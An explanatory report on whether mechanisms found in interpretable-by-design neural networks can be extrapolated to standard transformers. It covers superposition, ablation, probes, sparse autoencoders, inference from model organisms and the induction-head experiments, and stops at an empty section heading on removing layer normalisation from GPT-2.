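# Interpretable-by-design architectures as evidence about standard transformers

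## Transformers, features and circuits, and what interpretable by design means

An interpretable-by-design neural network is one whose builders restrict its architecture or training so that people can read its internal workings. The restriction may be short wiring, a limited set of hidden states, fixed vectors for word senses, named concepts, or a small number of active neurons and weights. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017, and have no such restriction. Their basic training rewards only accurate text prediction. In this report, a standard transformer is one of these unrestricted networks (called a dense model when compared with a sparse one), and a constrained model is a network with a readability restriction. Researchers study constrained models partly for their own sake and partly in the hope that a mechanism found in one, meaning the internal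 steps that turn an input into an output, is also at work in standard transformers.

### How a transformer computes a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation for the "decoder-only" design used in today's large models.

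Each token has its own row, a vector of *d* numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. Older models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Newer ones usually encode position later, inside attention, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum that the model keeps for each token position. Every layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back. The final state at a position is therefore the embedding plus everything the model's components added.

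A layer has two blocks, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Layer normalisation comes before each block and keeps training stable. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and rescales the result by learned factors. Some current models leave out the subtraction.

Attention moves information between positions. The attention block contains several heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of each position up to and including *i*, and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. Softmax then turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back to the width of the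 residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, while the values and output matrix determine what it copies from them. For example, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it.

The MLP works on one position at a time. A first matrix expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, a non-linear function acts on each number separately, and a second matrix maps the list back to a vector of the original length. The simplest such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron is one entry of the list after the non-linear function. Its incoming weights determine the pattern it responds to, and it adds its outgoing vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Many recent models use a gated version, in which a second set of incoming weights produces a multiplier for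 each neuron.

After the last layer, the model applies one more normalisation, and then the unembedding matrix produces a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the unembedding is linear, each logit splits into a sum of contributions from every head and every neuron, provided the scale of the final normalisation is held fixed. Much interpretability work starts from this sum.

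Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The loss measures only the model's predictions, so two loss-matched models, meaning two with the same loss, may work quite differently inside.

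### Features, neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses, such as "this text is French" or "this token is inside a quotation". The field has not agreed on a sharper definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the third, though they acknowledged that it is slightly circular.

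Most research also assumes that features are directions. Feature *i* has a vector *wᵢ* and a strength *xᵢ*, and the activation vector is the sum *x₁w₁* + *x₂w₂* + … over the features present. No axis in the residual stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the matrices that read from it, and have the same model. But in an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with single neurons. A neuron that responds to one feature is monosemantic, and one that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic.

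Polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, if the feature directions are not aligned with the neuron axes. They are unavoidable under superposition, where a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

The arithmetic is easy to follow with three features in two dimensions. Space the directions 120 degrees apart:

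*w₁* = (1, 0), *w₂* = (−0.5, 0.87), *w₃* = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of them is −0.5. It would be zero if they were at right angles, and the non-zero value is the interference between the two features. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

| Features present (strength 1) | Stored vector | Dot products with *w₁*, *w₂*, *w₃* | After ReLU |
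|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the interference is all negative, so ReLU removes it and the readout is exact. With two present, each is read out at half strength. With all three, the vectors cancel and the result is the same as for an empty input. The first coordinate takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5 for the three features, so on its own it looks like a unit that reacts to all three features.

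Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. If each is present independently 1% of the time, exactly one is present 99 times as often as exactly two. More generally, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) states that for features of frequency *p*, interference from a feature that is present alone grows in proportion to *p*, while interference between features present together grows with *p*².

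Elhage and colleagues' experiments with small networks and synthetic data are consistent with this. In one experiment, a network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. A purely linear network never stored more features than it had dimensions. For three equally rare and equally important features, they identified the triangle above as the best arrangement. They said it was very unclear how far any of this extends to real networks.

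That question is now disputed. For some years, most of the field thought that language models' neurons look unreadable mainly because of superposition. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the classic evidence, and that neurons in one much-studied image network looked unreadable because of architectural faults and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly studied what activates them. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts simultaneously in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. On the other side, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. If standard transformers are already fairly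 readable, a constrained model has less to add, but researchers have a better chance of checking its mechanisms against those of a standard transformer.

### Tools for finding a mechanism

A circuit is a set of network parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers need to intervene on the network to establish one, not just observe it, because a part can be very active without affecting the output.

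The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher replaces a part's activation and measures how much the output changes. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. Zero may be a value that never occurs there in normal operation, in which case some of the damage comes from the unusual input and not from the loss of information. Mean ablation usually disrupts the network less. Ablation can also understate a part's importance. Ferrando and colleagues warn that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so a small effect is weak evidence that the part contributed nothing.

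Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Zhang and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a model correctly places the Space Needle in Seattle. The experimenters added random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which sharply reduced the probability of "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one layer and one position at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. Restoring early MLP blocks at the tokens of the name and late attention blocks at the final token recovered the most. The natural reading is that the model retrieves the fact at the first site and moves it to the second.

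A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of a frozen model. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. With enough training data, the probe may also have learned the task itself. To help test for this, researchers can train a second probe on randomised labels and compare its accuracy. To help test whether the model uses the information, they can delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the model's predictions get worse.

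Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. It computes a vector of strengths *a* = ReLU(*xW* + *b*), with one entry for each item on the list, and rebuilds *x* as the sum of the items weighted by *a*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*a*‖₁

where *x̂* is the rebuilt vector. The first term punishes bad reconstruction, and the second pushes most of the strengths to zero. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as *x*. Reconstruction is never perfect, and what is missing matters: Ferrando and colleagues cite a finding that these errors shift a model's predictions far more than random noise does. A transcoder has the same sparse form and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so that its units stand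 in for the block's computation, where those of a sparse autoencoder only describe a state.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computes and does not merely reproduce its output. The usual test for a circuit is to ablate everything outside it and check that the behaviour remains. This test is useful, but its result depends on the behaviour, the measure of success and the contrasting inputs the researcher picks.

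### What "by design" adds

All of these are post hoc tools, which researchers apply to a finished model. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) surveys the alternative, intrinsic methods, and distinguishes the two by causal necessity. A method counts as intrinsic if its readable components lie on the model's own path of computation, so that changing one changes the output. This includes a layer that forces every hidden state to be a combination of vectors from a fixed list, but not a sparse autoencoder trained alongside a model.

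The test depends on a component's position, though, not on what it represents. A component on the path can still represent a mix of unrelated things. According to the survey, sparse units may remain polysemantic, and there is no widely accepted measure of intrinsic interpretability. Some hybrid designs also let information bypass the readable part through a side channel to protect performance. Gao and colleagues still count these designs as intrinsic, but with some loss of fidelity.

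Some constraints change how a model is trained and leave its architecture alone. Brain-inspired modular training, which the survey does not cover, gives each neuron a position in space and adds a penalty on long connections to the loss. Weight-sparse training similarly keeps most weights at zero while the model learns. Other constraints are part of the architecture. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must first predict a set of named concepts and then compute its answer from them. Constraints can also be added by fine-tuning. B-cos language models are made by taking an ordinary pretrained model, replacing its linear maps with versions that respond most strongly when input and weights point in the same direction, and training it further. These categories overlap, since codebook features are an architectural bottleneck that researchers usually add by fine-tuning. The difference matters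 for later inferences because a fine-tuned model inherits its weights from a standard transformer, unlike a model trained under the constraint from the start.

The survey sorts designs by principle instead, into five families.

| Family | What the constraint demands | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | Operations with a plain mathematical form | Additive models, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, B-cos models |
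| Concept alignment | Predictions that pass through named or discrete concepts | Concept bottlenecks, codebook features |
| Representational decomposability | Hidden states that split into separately meaningful vectors | Backpack models, CoCoMix |
| Explicit modularisation | A router that sends each input to a few specialised sub-networks | MoE-X, MONET |
| Latent sparsity induction | Few active weights or neurons in an otherwise ordinary transformer | Weight-sparse transformers, gated MLPs |

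The last entry is hard to classify because gated MLPs are common in today's standard transformers and their designers were not trying to make them interpretable, so the line between constrained and standard architectures is not sharp. A more serious difficulty is that most of these designs have been tested only at small or moderate scale, while the standard models people most want to understand are very large.

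Suppose a researcher finds one attention head and a few neurons in a constrained model that together determine whether a verb should be singular or plural. Ablation confirms that the model depends on them. A standard transformer trained on the same text gets the same verbs right just as often. What can the researcher infer about how the standard transformer does this?

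## The argument from a constrained model to a standard one

The researcher in this example wants to conclude that the standard transformer also picks its verbs with one attention head and a few neurons. That conclusion depends on three premises, in which *m* stands for the mechanism in the constrained model.

1. The constrained model performs the task by *m*.
2. A standard transformer performs the task about as well, and the two models behave alike.
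3. Networks that are alike in task, data and behaviour use like mechanisms.

Therefore the standard transformer uses *m*.

Researchers seldom state the argument in full, but some of their work depends on it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small weight-sparse transformers and traced the circuits behind simple Python tasks. Sparse training is too inefficient for frontier models, so they want to know whether these circuits are "mechanistically analogous" to those in dense models. They propose building a series of "interpretable model organisms", up to the capability of GPT-3, to learn which circuit patterns to look for in frontier models. They call it only "plausible" that sparse and dense models share such patterns.

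### Four strengths of conclusion

"The standard transformer uses *m*" is one of several conclusions a researcher might draw, and the weaker ones need less evidence.

- **Possible.** Some network can do the task by *m*. This follows from premise 1 alone. If the constrained model is an ordinary transformer with many zero weights, then a standard transformer of the same size could hold exactly those weights. A model with a special extra layer gives no such guarantee.
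- **Worth testing.** *m* is a good enough guess about the standard transformer to justify looking for it there.
- **Same algorithm.** The standard transformer computes the same intermediate quantities from one another in the same way, wherever it keeps them.
- **Same units.** It also keeps them in corresponding heads, neurons or other parts.

Biologists face a similar choice when they study animals to learn about people. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, distinguish animal models that suggest hypotheses about humans from those that test causal claims about them. The first kind only has to resemble people in function, while the second must have no causally relevant differences from people. They think animals are legitimate models for suggesting hypotheses but probably not for testing causal claims.

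"Same" also needs a definition. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which circuits in two models may correspond: they may do the same job, sit at similar depths, appear at similar points in training, connect to other parts in similar ways, or occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations. Doing the same job is the minimum, but different circuits can do it in different ways. Similar connections are better evidence that the circuits use the same algorithm, while depth and region are more relevant to whether they use the same units. Two standard transformers with identical architecture and data can still put a given function in differently numbered heads of a layer, because the order of heads is arbitrary. "Same units" has to mean that the parts can be paired up, even if their numbers differ. To compare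 different architectures, researchers may need a learned map that translates one model's activations into the other's.

### Objections to the premises

Premise 1, that the constrained model works by *m*, assumes that the evidence fits only one mechanism. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every sub-network, or circuit, alone, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for ways to interpret the neurons as logic gates whose values follow from one another as the activations do. They found about 536 such interpretations per circuit on average.

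They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for places in the network that might implement it. To test a placement, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements that passed perfectly, including some for each.

When hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Picking the sparsest circuit did not single out an explanation either, and Méloux and colleagues question why one extra node should rule out an entirely different account. They acknowledge that language models may differ from these toy networks, but want to see that demonstrated. Networks that had to learn several logic functions at once, up to four, admitted fewer explanations,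 perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Weight-sparse models also have little spare capacity, so they may also admit fewer explanations.

Premise 1 gains support if the circuit passes the usual ablation test and the behaviour also fails without the circuit. Correctly predicting an unusual failure is stronger evidence, because rival explanations of the normal behaviour may not predict it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found a circuit that decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. The full model did make this mistake. The researchers still regard their ablation method as an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

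Premise 2, that the two models behave alike, is easy to overrate because researchers usually match models on average loss, and two models with the same average loss can do badly on different tokens. Comparing the models token by token is better, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report that their sparse and dense models mostly do badly on the same tokens. Testing the models on unusual inputs is better still. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, so a dense model with a matching loss is usually small and weak. To draw conclusions about a frontier model, researchers need a further inference from small standard transformers to large ones.

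Premise 3, that similar networks use similar mechanisms, is the weakest as a general rule. LaFollette and Shanks call inferring the same mechanism from the same function the "modeller's functional fallacy". Birds and mammals both saturate their blood with oxygen, but air flows one way through a bird's lungs and in and out of a mammal's. Humans and pigs both make phenol soluble enough to excrete, but humans attach sulphate to about 80% of it, while pigs attach glucuronic acid to about 95%. Constrained models raise a further worry, because their builders added the constraint specifically to change what happens inside the model.

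XOR shows how the premise can fail in a network with only two hidden neurons. One solution works with the sum of the bits and another with their differences:

Sum network: ReLU(*a* + *b*) − 2·ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

Difference network: ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

| Input (*a*, *b*) | Sum network: neurons | Output | Difference network: neurons | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
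| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The sum network counts the ones and subtracts a correction when there are two. The difference network has a separate neuron for each way of getting the answer 1. Both give the exact answer for all four possible pairs of bits, so comparing their outputs on bits can't distinguish them. Their outputs do differ on the input (0.5, 0.5). Ablating the right-hand neuron by setting it to zero also distinguishes them, because this changes the sum network's answer only for (1, 1) and the difference network's only for (0, 1).

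An L1 penalty adds the absolute values of all weights and biases to the training loss. These total 8 in the sum network and 6 in the difference network, so the penalty favors the difference network. Rescaling can lower both totals. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged. If the absolute values of the incoming weights and bias sum to *s* and the outgoing weight has absolute value *t*, the lowest total for that neuron is 2√(*st*). With the best rescaling, the total is 2√2 + 2√6, or about 7.7, for the sum network and 4√2, or about 5.7, for the difference network, so the penalty still favors the difference network. A researcher who found this network under the penalty could be wrong to conclude that networks trained without the penalty also work with differences.

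The researcher could also be right. Standard training often includes a penalty on squared weights, and with the weights as written this also favours the difference network, by 6 to 10. The L1 penalty would then push towards a solution that standard training already favoured. So premise 3 is best read as a claim about which mechanisms training tends to find, and the way to support it is to compare many separately trained networks. Trott, for instance, found that heads attending to the previous token appear at consistent times in training but not in consistent places. Shared odd failures are also evidence, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that long lists cause similarly capable dense models to fail too.

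### What a constraint can do to a mechanism

Learning what a constraint did requires comparing the constrained model with its counterparts, which are networks trained in the same way on the same data without the constraint. There should be several counterparts, because training starts from random weights and may reach different solutions. A constraint can have four effects on a mechanism *m*.

The constraint **reveals** the mechanism *m* if the standard counterparts already have *m* in corresponding units and the constraint only makes it easier to see. It **relocates** *m* if the counterparts compute the same intermediate quantities in the same way, but in other units or in directions that span several units. It **selects** *m* if standard training sometimes produces *m* and sometimes another mechanism that fits the data equally well, and the constraint makes *m* more likely. It **creates**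 *m* if standard training almost never produces *m*.

The L1 penalty on the XOR networks is a case of selection if standard training finds both solutions. A small extension gives a case of relocation. Suppose that a later layer needs to know which of the two bits was 1, so the difference network has to pass on both of its neurons' outputs, *u* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) and *v* = ReLU(*b* − *a*). It could store them in a hidden state as the pair (*u*, *v*), or it could store a rotated version:

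*p* = 0.8*u* − 0.6*v*, *q* = 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*

The rotated model stores two signals, *u* and *v*, as *p* = 0.8*u* − 0.6*v* and *q* = 0.6*u* + 0.8*v*. The later layer can recover them exactly, as *u* = 0.8*p* + 0.6*q* and *v* = −0.6*p* + 0.8*q*, so the algorithm is unchanged. But the units now look polysemantic, because each responds to both signals. Setting *p* to zero damages both signals, while removing the direction (0.8, 0.6) from the hidden state erases only *u*. The absolute values of the weights that write and read this state sum to 5.6, against 4 when each signal has its own unit, so an L1 penalty would move the signals back onto separate units. Such a rotation is harmless in the residual stream, but not among MLP neurons.

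A constraint can create intermediate steps in a network's computation. Suppose a network must add four bits, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, but each neuron may read only two inputs. The network has to compute partial sums first, such as *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Without this rule, one neuron can add all four bits at once, so the network doesn't need the partial sums.

| Effect of the constraint | What points to it | What one may conclude about a standard transformer |
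|---|---|---|
| Reveal | Ablating matching units has matching effects | Same algorithm in the same units |
| Relocate | Single units give mixed effects, but interventions on the right directions reproduce *m* | Same algorithm |
| Select | Some counterparts use *m* and others use a rival | *m* is worth testing, with odds equal to the share of counterparts that use it |
| Create | *m* is missing from counterpart after counterpart | *m* is possible |

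Relocation is the hardest effect to establish, because a search over all directions can find things that are not there. Even a much more limited search gave Méloux and colleagues 159 perfect placements. A sensible control is to run the same search for a rival algorithm, and again on a network with random weights. If those searches also succeed, finding *m* is only weak evidence that the standard model uses it.

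One can also remove the constraint from a trained model and continue training. If *m* disappears, the constraint was probably sustaining it. If *m* survives, standard training can maintain it but might never have produced it from a random initialization. Whether a constraint selects a mechanism or creates one is a matter of degree, and the same constraint may reveal one part of a circuit while relocating another.

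### Model organisms and the extrapolator's circle

All of these tests require work on standard networks, which raises the question of what the constrained model was for. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this problem for biology and social science in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries* and named it the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* recounts that people study a model organism because they cannot study the target fully. But to know that the organism resembles the target in the ways that matter, they seem to need the knowledge that the organism was meant to supply. Assuming a resemblance until someone finds a difference doesn't solve the problem, because it would make extrapolation easiest where people know least.

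Steel's reply is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the model organism. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ, preferably at a late bottleneck through which every effect must pass. If the cause's effect reaches that bottleneck in the target, no earlier difference has blocked it, so researchers do not need to trace every earlier step.

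Steel's main case is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes liver cancer in rats but did not in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. Researchers could not deliberately expose people, so they compared how the three species process the toxin. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxified it very effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in the laboratory also developed the same type of mutation as rat cells. On this evidence, the rat was the better model for humans.

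The reply has two limits that matter for neural networks. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, objects that the reply establishes that a cause has its effect in the target, but not by which mechanism, since several mechanisms can produce the same data. In the verb example, if the standard transformer uses the subject's number, that information must be in the residual stream where the model predicts the verb. A researcher can alter it there and check whether the predicted verb changes from singular to plural. If it does, the model uses the information, but the result would be the same whether one head or twenty had brought it there. To argue that the constrained and standard models use the same algorithm, the researcher must also compare the earlier steps, beginning with those that the constraint was most likely to change.

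Khosrowi's objection concerns prediction. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed and developed cancer, and the task was to connect the two. But when nobody has tried an intervention in the target, observational data contain no evidence of how it would work. The same problem arises for questions about a model that nobody has trained yet.

The circle is less of a problem for existing models than it is in medicine. Researchers with a model's weights can change any activation and repeat the run as often as they like. But they don't know what to look for, and testing a specific mechanism is usually much easier than finding it among all the possible ones. A constrained model can therefore be useful by suggesting mechanisms to test, even if every conclusion about the standard transformer has to come from tests on the standard transformer.

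Finding *m* in a standard transformer would still not show that it works alone. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* describes the trial of TGN1412, a drug that activates immune cells through a receptor whose outer part is identical in humans and the monkeys used for testing. Six volunteers received one five-hundredth of the dose that had been safe in monkeys and suffered a catastrophic immune reaction, probably because a type of human cell carries the receptor but its monkey equivalent does not. Humans had the mechanism seen in monkeys, but also had others that responded to the drug. Similarly, the transformer might run *m* alongside other circuits for the same task.

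According to the same paper, finding the same result in many different models can increase confidence before anyone knows the target's mechanism. Feeding cholesterol to rabbits damaged their arteries, and later experiments found the same in other species, though not in rats or dogs. The effect was therefore less likely to depend on some peculiarity of rabbits. Similarly, if a penalty on long wiring, a limit on active weights and a list of discrete hidden states all led to *m*, no single constraint would explain the result. But these constraints may share a bias towards simple mechanisms, which could explain why they agree.

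## Constraints as interventions and as measuring instruments

Researchers use constraints in two ways. In an intervention, they vary the constraint and compare the result with a control to learn how the mechanism responds, so a change in the mechanism is the finding. In a measurement, they use the constraint as an instrument for reading a mechanism that the standard transformer already has, so it must leave that mechanism unchanged or distort it in a known way. The constraint may reveal the mechanism, or relocate it if researchers can trace where it went, but the measurement fails if the constraint selects or creates the mechanism.

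The same constraint can serve as an intervention or as a measuring instrument. For example, a researcher could penalize attention heads for the number of earlier tokens they read from, train ten models under increasingly strong penalties, and count the heads that take part in copying text in each. This is an intervention, and it shows how copying depends on the strength of the penalty. Another researcher could train one model under one penalty, find nine copying heads, and report that the standard model copies with those nine. That uses the constrained model to measure the standard one, so the result is only as reliable as the evidence that the penalty did not change how the model copies.

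People often misread results by confusing the two uses of a constraint. If an intervention makes a mechanism appear, that doesn't show that the mechanism exists in models without the intervention. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part did nothing in the original model because the loss barely changed after removing it and doing some retraining. The rest of the network may have learned to do without it.

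### Tests for an instrument

A constraint used as a measuring instrument should change the model's loss and outputs very little, including on unusual inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed why testing on ordinary inputs isn't enough. They trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal states by reducing their dimensions or grouping them into clusters. The simplified versions were more faithful to the originals on familiar kinds of input than on inputs that required systematic generalisation, where each version sometimes generalised when the other did not.

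Two networks can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so researchers should also check whether the instrument recovers the mechanism of a network they already understand. When the mechanism is unknown, they can compare the result with that of an independent method, preferably one that involves no retraining.

An instrument should also find no mechanism in a transformer with random weights, which has learned none. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied this check to sparse autoencoders and found that several common quality scores did not always separate trained networks from random ones. One possible reason is that the input data already has sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. The method in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) passes the check. It looks for features such that each output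 of a computation depends on only a few of its inputs, and these dependencies were always substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones.

This last check needs care when the constraint involves further training, because enough training turns a random network into a trained one. The comparison is fair when both networks get the same small amount of further training.

### Induction heads and smeared keys

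The experiment that discovered induction heads is a clear case of an intervention. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads in attention-only models, small transformers without MLPs. They also ignored layer normalisation in their analysis. These two simplifications let them write a model's output as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to logits. One-layer models contained bigram statistics, which record which token tends to follow the current one, and skip-trigram statistics, which record how some earlier token changes those odds. Two-layer models also had induction heads.

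Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", split into the tokens "Durs" and "ley", and later reaches "Durs" again. The induction circuit predicts "ley" in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The position of the first "ley" now also holds the information that "Durs" came before.
2. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token with this information at every earlier position. It finds a match at "ley", attends there and raises the logit of "ley".

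The rule works for any pair of tokens, even if they never occurred together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head as one that attends and copies in this way on repeated sequences of random tokens.

A one-layer model lacks these heads because it has no earlier layer to do the first step. The key at "ley" is computed only from "ley" and perhaps its position, so it contains no information about the "Durs" before it. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) formalized this limit in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They proved that if a one-layer transformer with *h* heads, dimension *m* and *p* bits of precision solves the task for every sequence of length *n*, then the product *hmp* must grow at least in proportion to *n*.

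In the proof, Alice has a list of *k* bits, and Bob must use a message from her to name the bit at a position only he knows. They write a sequence with a marker before each of Alice's bits. Bob sets the marker at his position to "?" and the others to 0, and the sequence ends with another "?". Solving the induction task at the end means naming the bit after the earlier "?", which is Bob's answer. In a single layer, each head takes a weighted average over tokens, so Alice can summarise all her tokens with one average and one total weight per head. With *h* heads, dimension *m* and *p* bits of precision, that takes about *hmp* bits. No message shorter than *k* bits can always work, so *hmp* must be at least roughly *k*. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length *n*.

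But the theorem concerns very long sequences. Olsson and colleagues used texts of 512 tokens, and eight heads of dimension 64 at 16 bits give a product of 8,192, so the bound does not explain why their one-layer models failed. More likely, they failed because training did not produce a way to do the task without the earlier head.

Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads cause in-context learning, which they measured as how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same window. The models also got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", a mistake characteristic of induction heads. But these changes could have had a common cause. Perhaps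 the models were learning to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.

To separate these explanations, they changed the architecture so that one head could do the whole job. In a "smeared key" model, each head replaces the key at position *j* with a mixture:

*kⱼ*′ = *s*·*kⱼ* + (1 − *s*)·*kⱼ₋₁*

Each head learns its own *s* between 0 and 1, where *s* = 1 gives an ordinary head. At *s* = 0, the key at "ley" is the key of "Durs", so a head that matches keys to the current token "Durs" attends directly to "ley".

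If induction heads are the main mechanism, one-layer models should now show the jump, and deeper models might show it sooner. If they are one of several mechanisms, part of the gain might come early and the rest at the usual time. The one-layer smeared model gained in-context learning, unlike the ordinary one-layer model, and smeared models with two or more layers gained it earlier than ordinary models of the same depth. The one-layer result also counts against the common cause, because a one-layer model cannot combine layers.

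The intervention could have affected more than induction, because smeared keys help with any task that requires finding a token by what came before it. Olsson and colleagues also trained each model only once. They concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, but rated the experiment as weak evidence about large models. The smeared model is also unsuitable as a measuring instrument. It can do induction with one head, but we can't infer from this how many heads a standard transformer uses, because a standard transformer's keys are not smeared.

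Researchers have since intervened on training data as well. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports that Wang and Murfet could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a model with 3 million parameters by giving some tokens more weight in training. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that the time an induction head takes to form in a simplified transformer on a minimal task grows with the square of the context length.

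### From attention-only models to full transformers

The hypothesis drawn from attention-only models still had to be tested in ordinary transformers. Olsson and colleagues ablated heads in their small models and found that induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning in the models without MLPs. In the small models with MLPs, the ablations showed that these heads contribute, but gave only suggestive evidence that they are the main mechanism, because in-context learning could also come from MLPs and attention working together. The researchers did not ablate heads in their large models, but in a model with 13 billion parameters they found heads that copied random sequences and also did more abstract matching, such as attending to the corresponding word in another language.

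Later ablations tested larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) used a synthetic prediction task. Removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance and severely impaired one with 3 billion, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small open models it examined, but ablating the MLP in the top head's layer hurt copying about as much as ablating the head itself, or more. In one model, the drop was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head.

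The importance of induction heads also depends on the task and the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared a standard model with models that add layers during training or apply the same layers repeatedly. The modified models relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. In all three kinds of model, however, removing function-vector heads, which carry information about what the task is, harmed learning from a few examples more than removing induction heads did.

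The same behaviour can also come from different circuits. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second way to do induction. A head in an earlier layer attends from the current "Durs" to the previous one and copies back its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one and attends there. The models in which they first found induction heads can't do this, because they don't store positions in the residual stream. So the behaviour carried over to GPT-2, but the algorithm only partly did.

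### Removing layer normalisation from GPT-2

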